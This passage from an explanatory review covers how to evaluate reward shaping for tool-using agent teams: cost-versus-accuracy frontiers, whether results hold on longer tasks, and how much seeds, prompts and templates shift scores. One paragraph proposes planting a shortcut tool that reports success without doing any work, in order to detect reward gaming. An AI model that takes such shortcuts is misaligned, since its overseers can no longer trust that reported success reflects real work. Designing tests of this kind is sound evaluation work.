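If a shaped team succeeds more often and makes fewer calls than another team, that only shows it beats one setting of the other team. Ye and colleagues tested two effort levels for each model, which is better than one, but a lower call limit alone might have saved some of the untrained 9-billion-parameter model's calls. AdaTIR's comparison with OTC had a related problem because the two methods had different limits.

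A designer can also mix two existing teams. Sending half of the tasks to the outcome-only team that averages 5 calls and half to the version that averages 20 would solve 59.5% of tasks with an average of 12.5 calls. Because agents can be mixed this way, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) draws straight lines between the best agents on its plots of accuracy and cost. A new method improves the trade-off only if its point lies above these lines. If the two methods' ranges of call counts don't overlap at all, the designer has to test more call budgets before comparing them.

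The horizontal axis should include every agent's work, and its unit can change the comparison. In the leaderboard's results, Claude Opus 4.1 was among the best trade-offs on three of eight benchmarks when the axis showed tokens, but on only one when it showed dollars. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) recommends reporting the separate measurements before combining them, because a single total can hide a decrease in one that came with an increase in another. For a team, this means plotting money, total calls, tokens and waiting time separately.

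### After training: longer tasks and planted shortcuts

A team trained on tasks that need three to five calls may learn to stop after about five, even when a task needs more. To test for this, the designer can group new tasks by how many calls they need, such as 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 20, and raise the call limit so that the longest tasks remain solvable. If the team trained with the shaped reward matches the team trained only on outcomes in the first group but scores 10 points lower in the last, it has probably learned from the shaped reward to stop too early.

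Zhang similarly argues that results from short whole rollouts may overstate how well credit assignment works. Most academic methods in the survey train on at most about 100 steps, while Moonshot reports thousands in use. Zhang also notes that the number of agents may differ between training and use. A test should therefore use the team size and task length expected in practice.

The designer can also include an opportunity to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds shortcuts to text-based games, designed so that software can detect when an agent uses one. A team's test could include a tool that reports success without doing anything. If the shaped team used it more often than the outcome-only team, that would be direct evidence that shaping had increased gaming.

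### How seeds, prompts and templates change the results

In their June 2026 study, Liu and colleagues measured how much a tool-use score depends on how the test is run. They used the multi-turn part of BFCL, the tool-calling benchmark that *Synthesize and Reward* also used. The first four rows of the table show the results of changing only the test, with no training.

| Change | Effect on the multi-turn score |
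|---|---|
| Different random seed | Up to about 3 points |
| Separate messages for each turn instead of one message with the whole history | Gain of 6 to 8 points |
| Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the history | Gain of 2 to 5 points |
| More detailed system prompt, for Qwen3-4B | Gain of 14.5 points |
| Reinforcement learning, compared with Qwen3-4B on the detailed prompt | Gain of 2.2 points |

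Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 22.7% with the benchmark's default system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and 37.2% with a more detailed one. After reinforcement learning it scored 39.4%. Training therefore appears to add 16.7 points when compared with the default prompt, but only 2.2 when compared with the detailed one.

Adding two instructions to the prompt raised the score from 22.9% to 36.0% in single runs, while repeating the default prompt twice barely changed it, so the gain came from the new prompt's content rather than its length. One instruction was to make no further calls once a tool call had fulfilled the request. A designer who wants fewer calls should therefore try such an instruction first and include it in the outcome-only control. Otherwise, the designer may credit the reward with a reduction in calls that the instruction alone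 would have achieved.

The gain from training also varied between benchmarks and training sets. On ACEBench, another test of tool use, the untrained model scored 65.4% and the first trained model 66.0%. Liu and colleagues then retrained the model on more data, with other changes to the settings, and it scored 77.5%.

Differences in templates and prompts mainly affect comparisons between papers. If two teams take the test with the same settings, much of the effect cancels, although one team may still benefit more from a particular prompt. Random variation remains even then. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when the software was set to always choose the most likely next token.

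A reported gain of 2 points from one training run per method is weak evidence. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between training runs, an experiment needs about 9 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a 1-point difference, it needs about 36. Repeated tests of one trained model don't measure how much the results would vary if the designer trained it again.

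The same caution applies to claims that a shaped reward saves calls without reducing success. Three runs could easily show no significant difference even if success fell by 2 points. The designer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, then run enough tests to show that the true loss is probably smaller.
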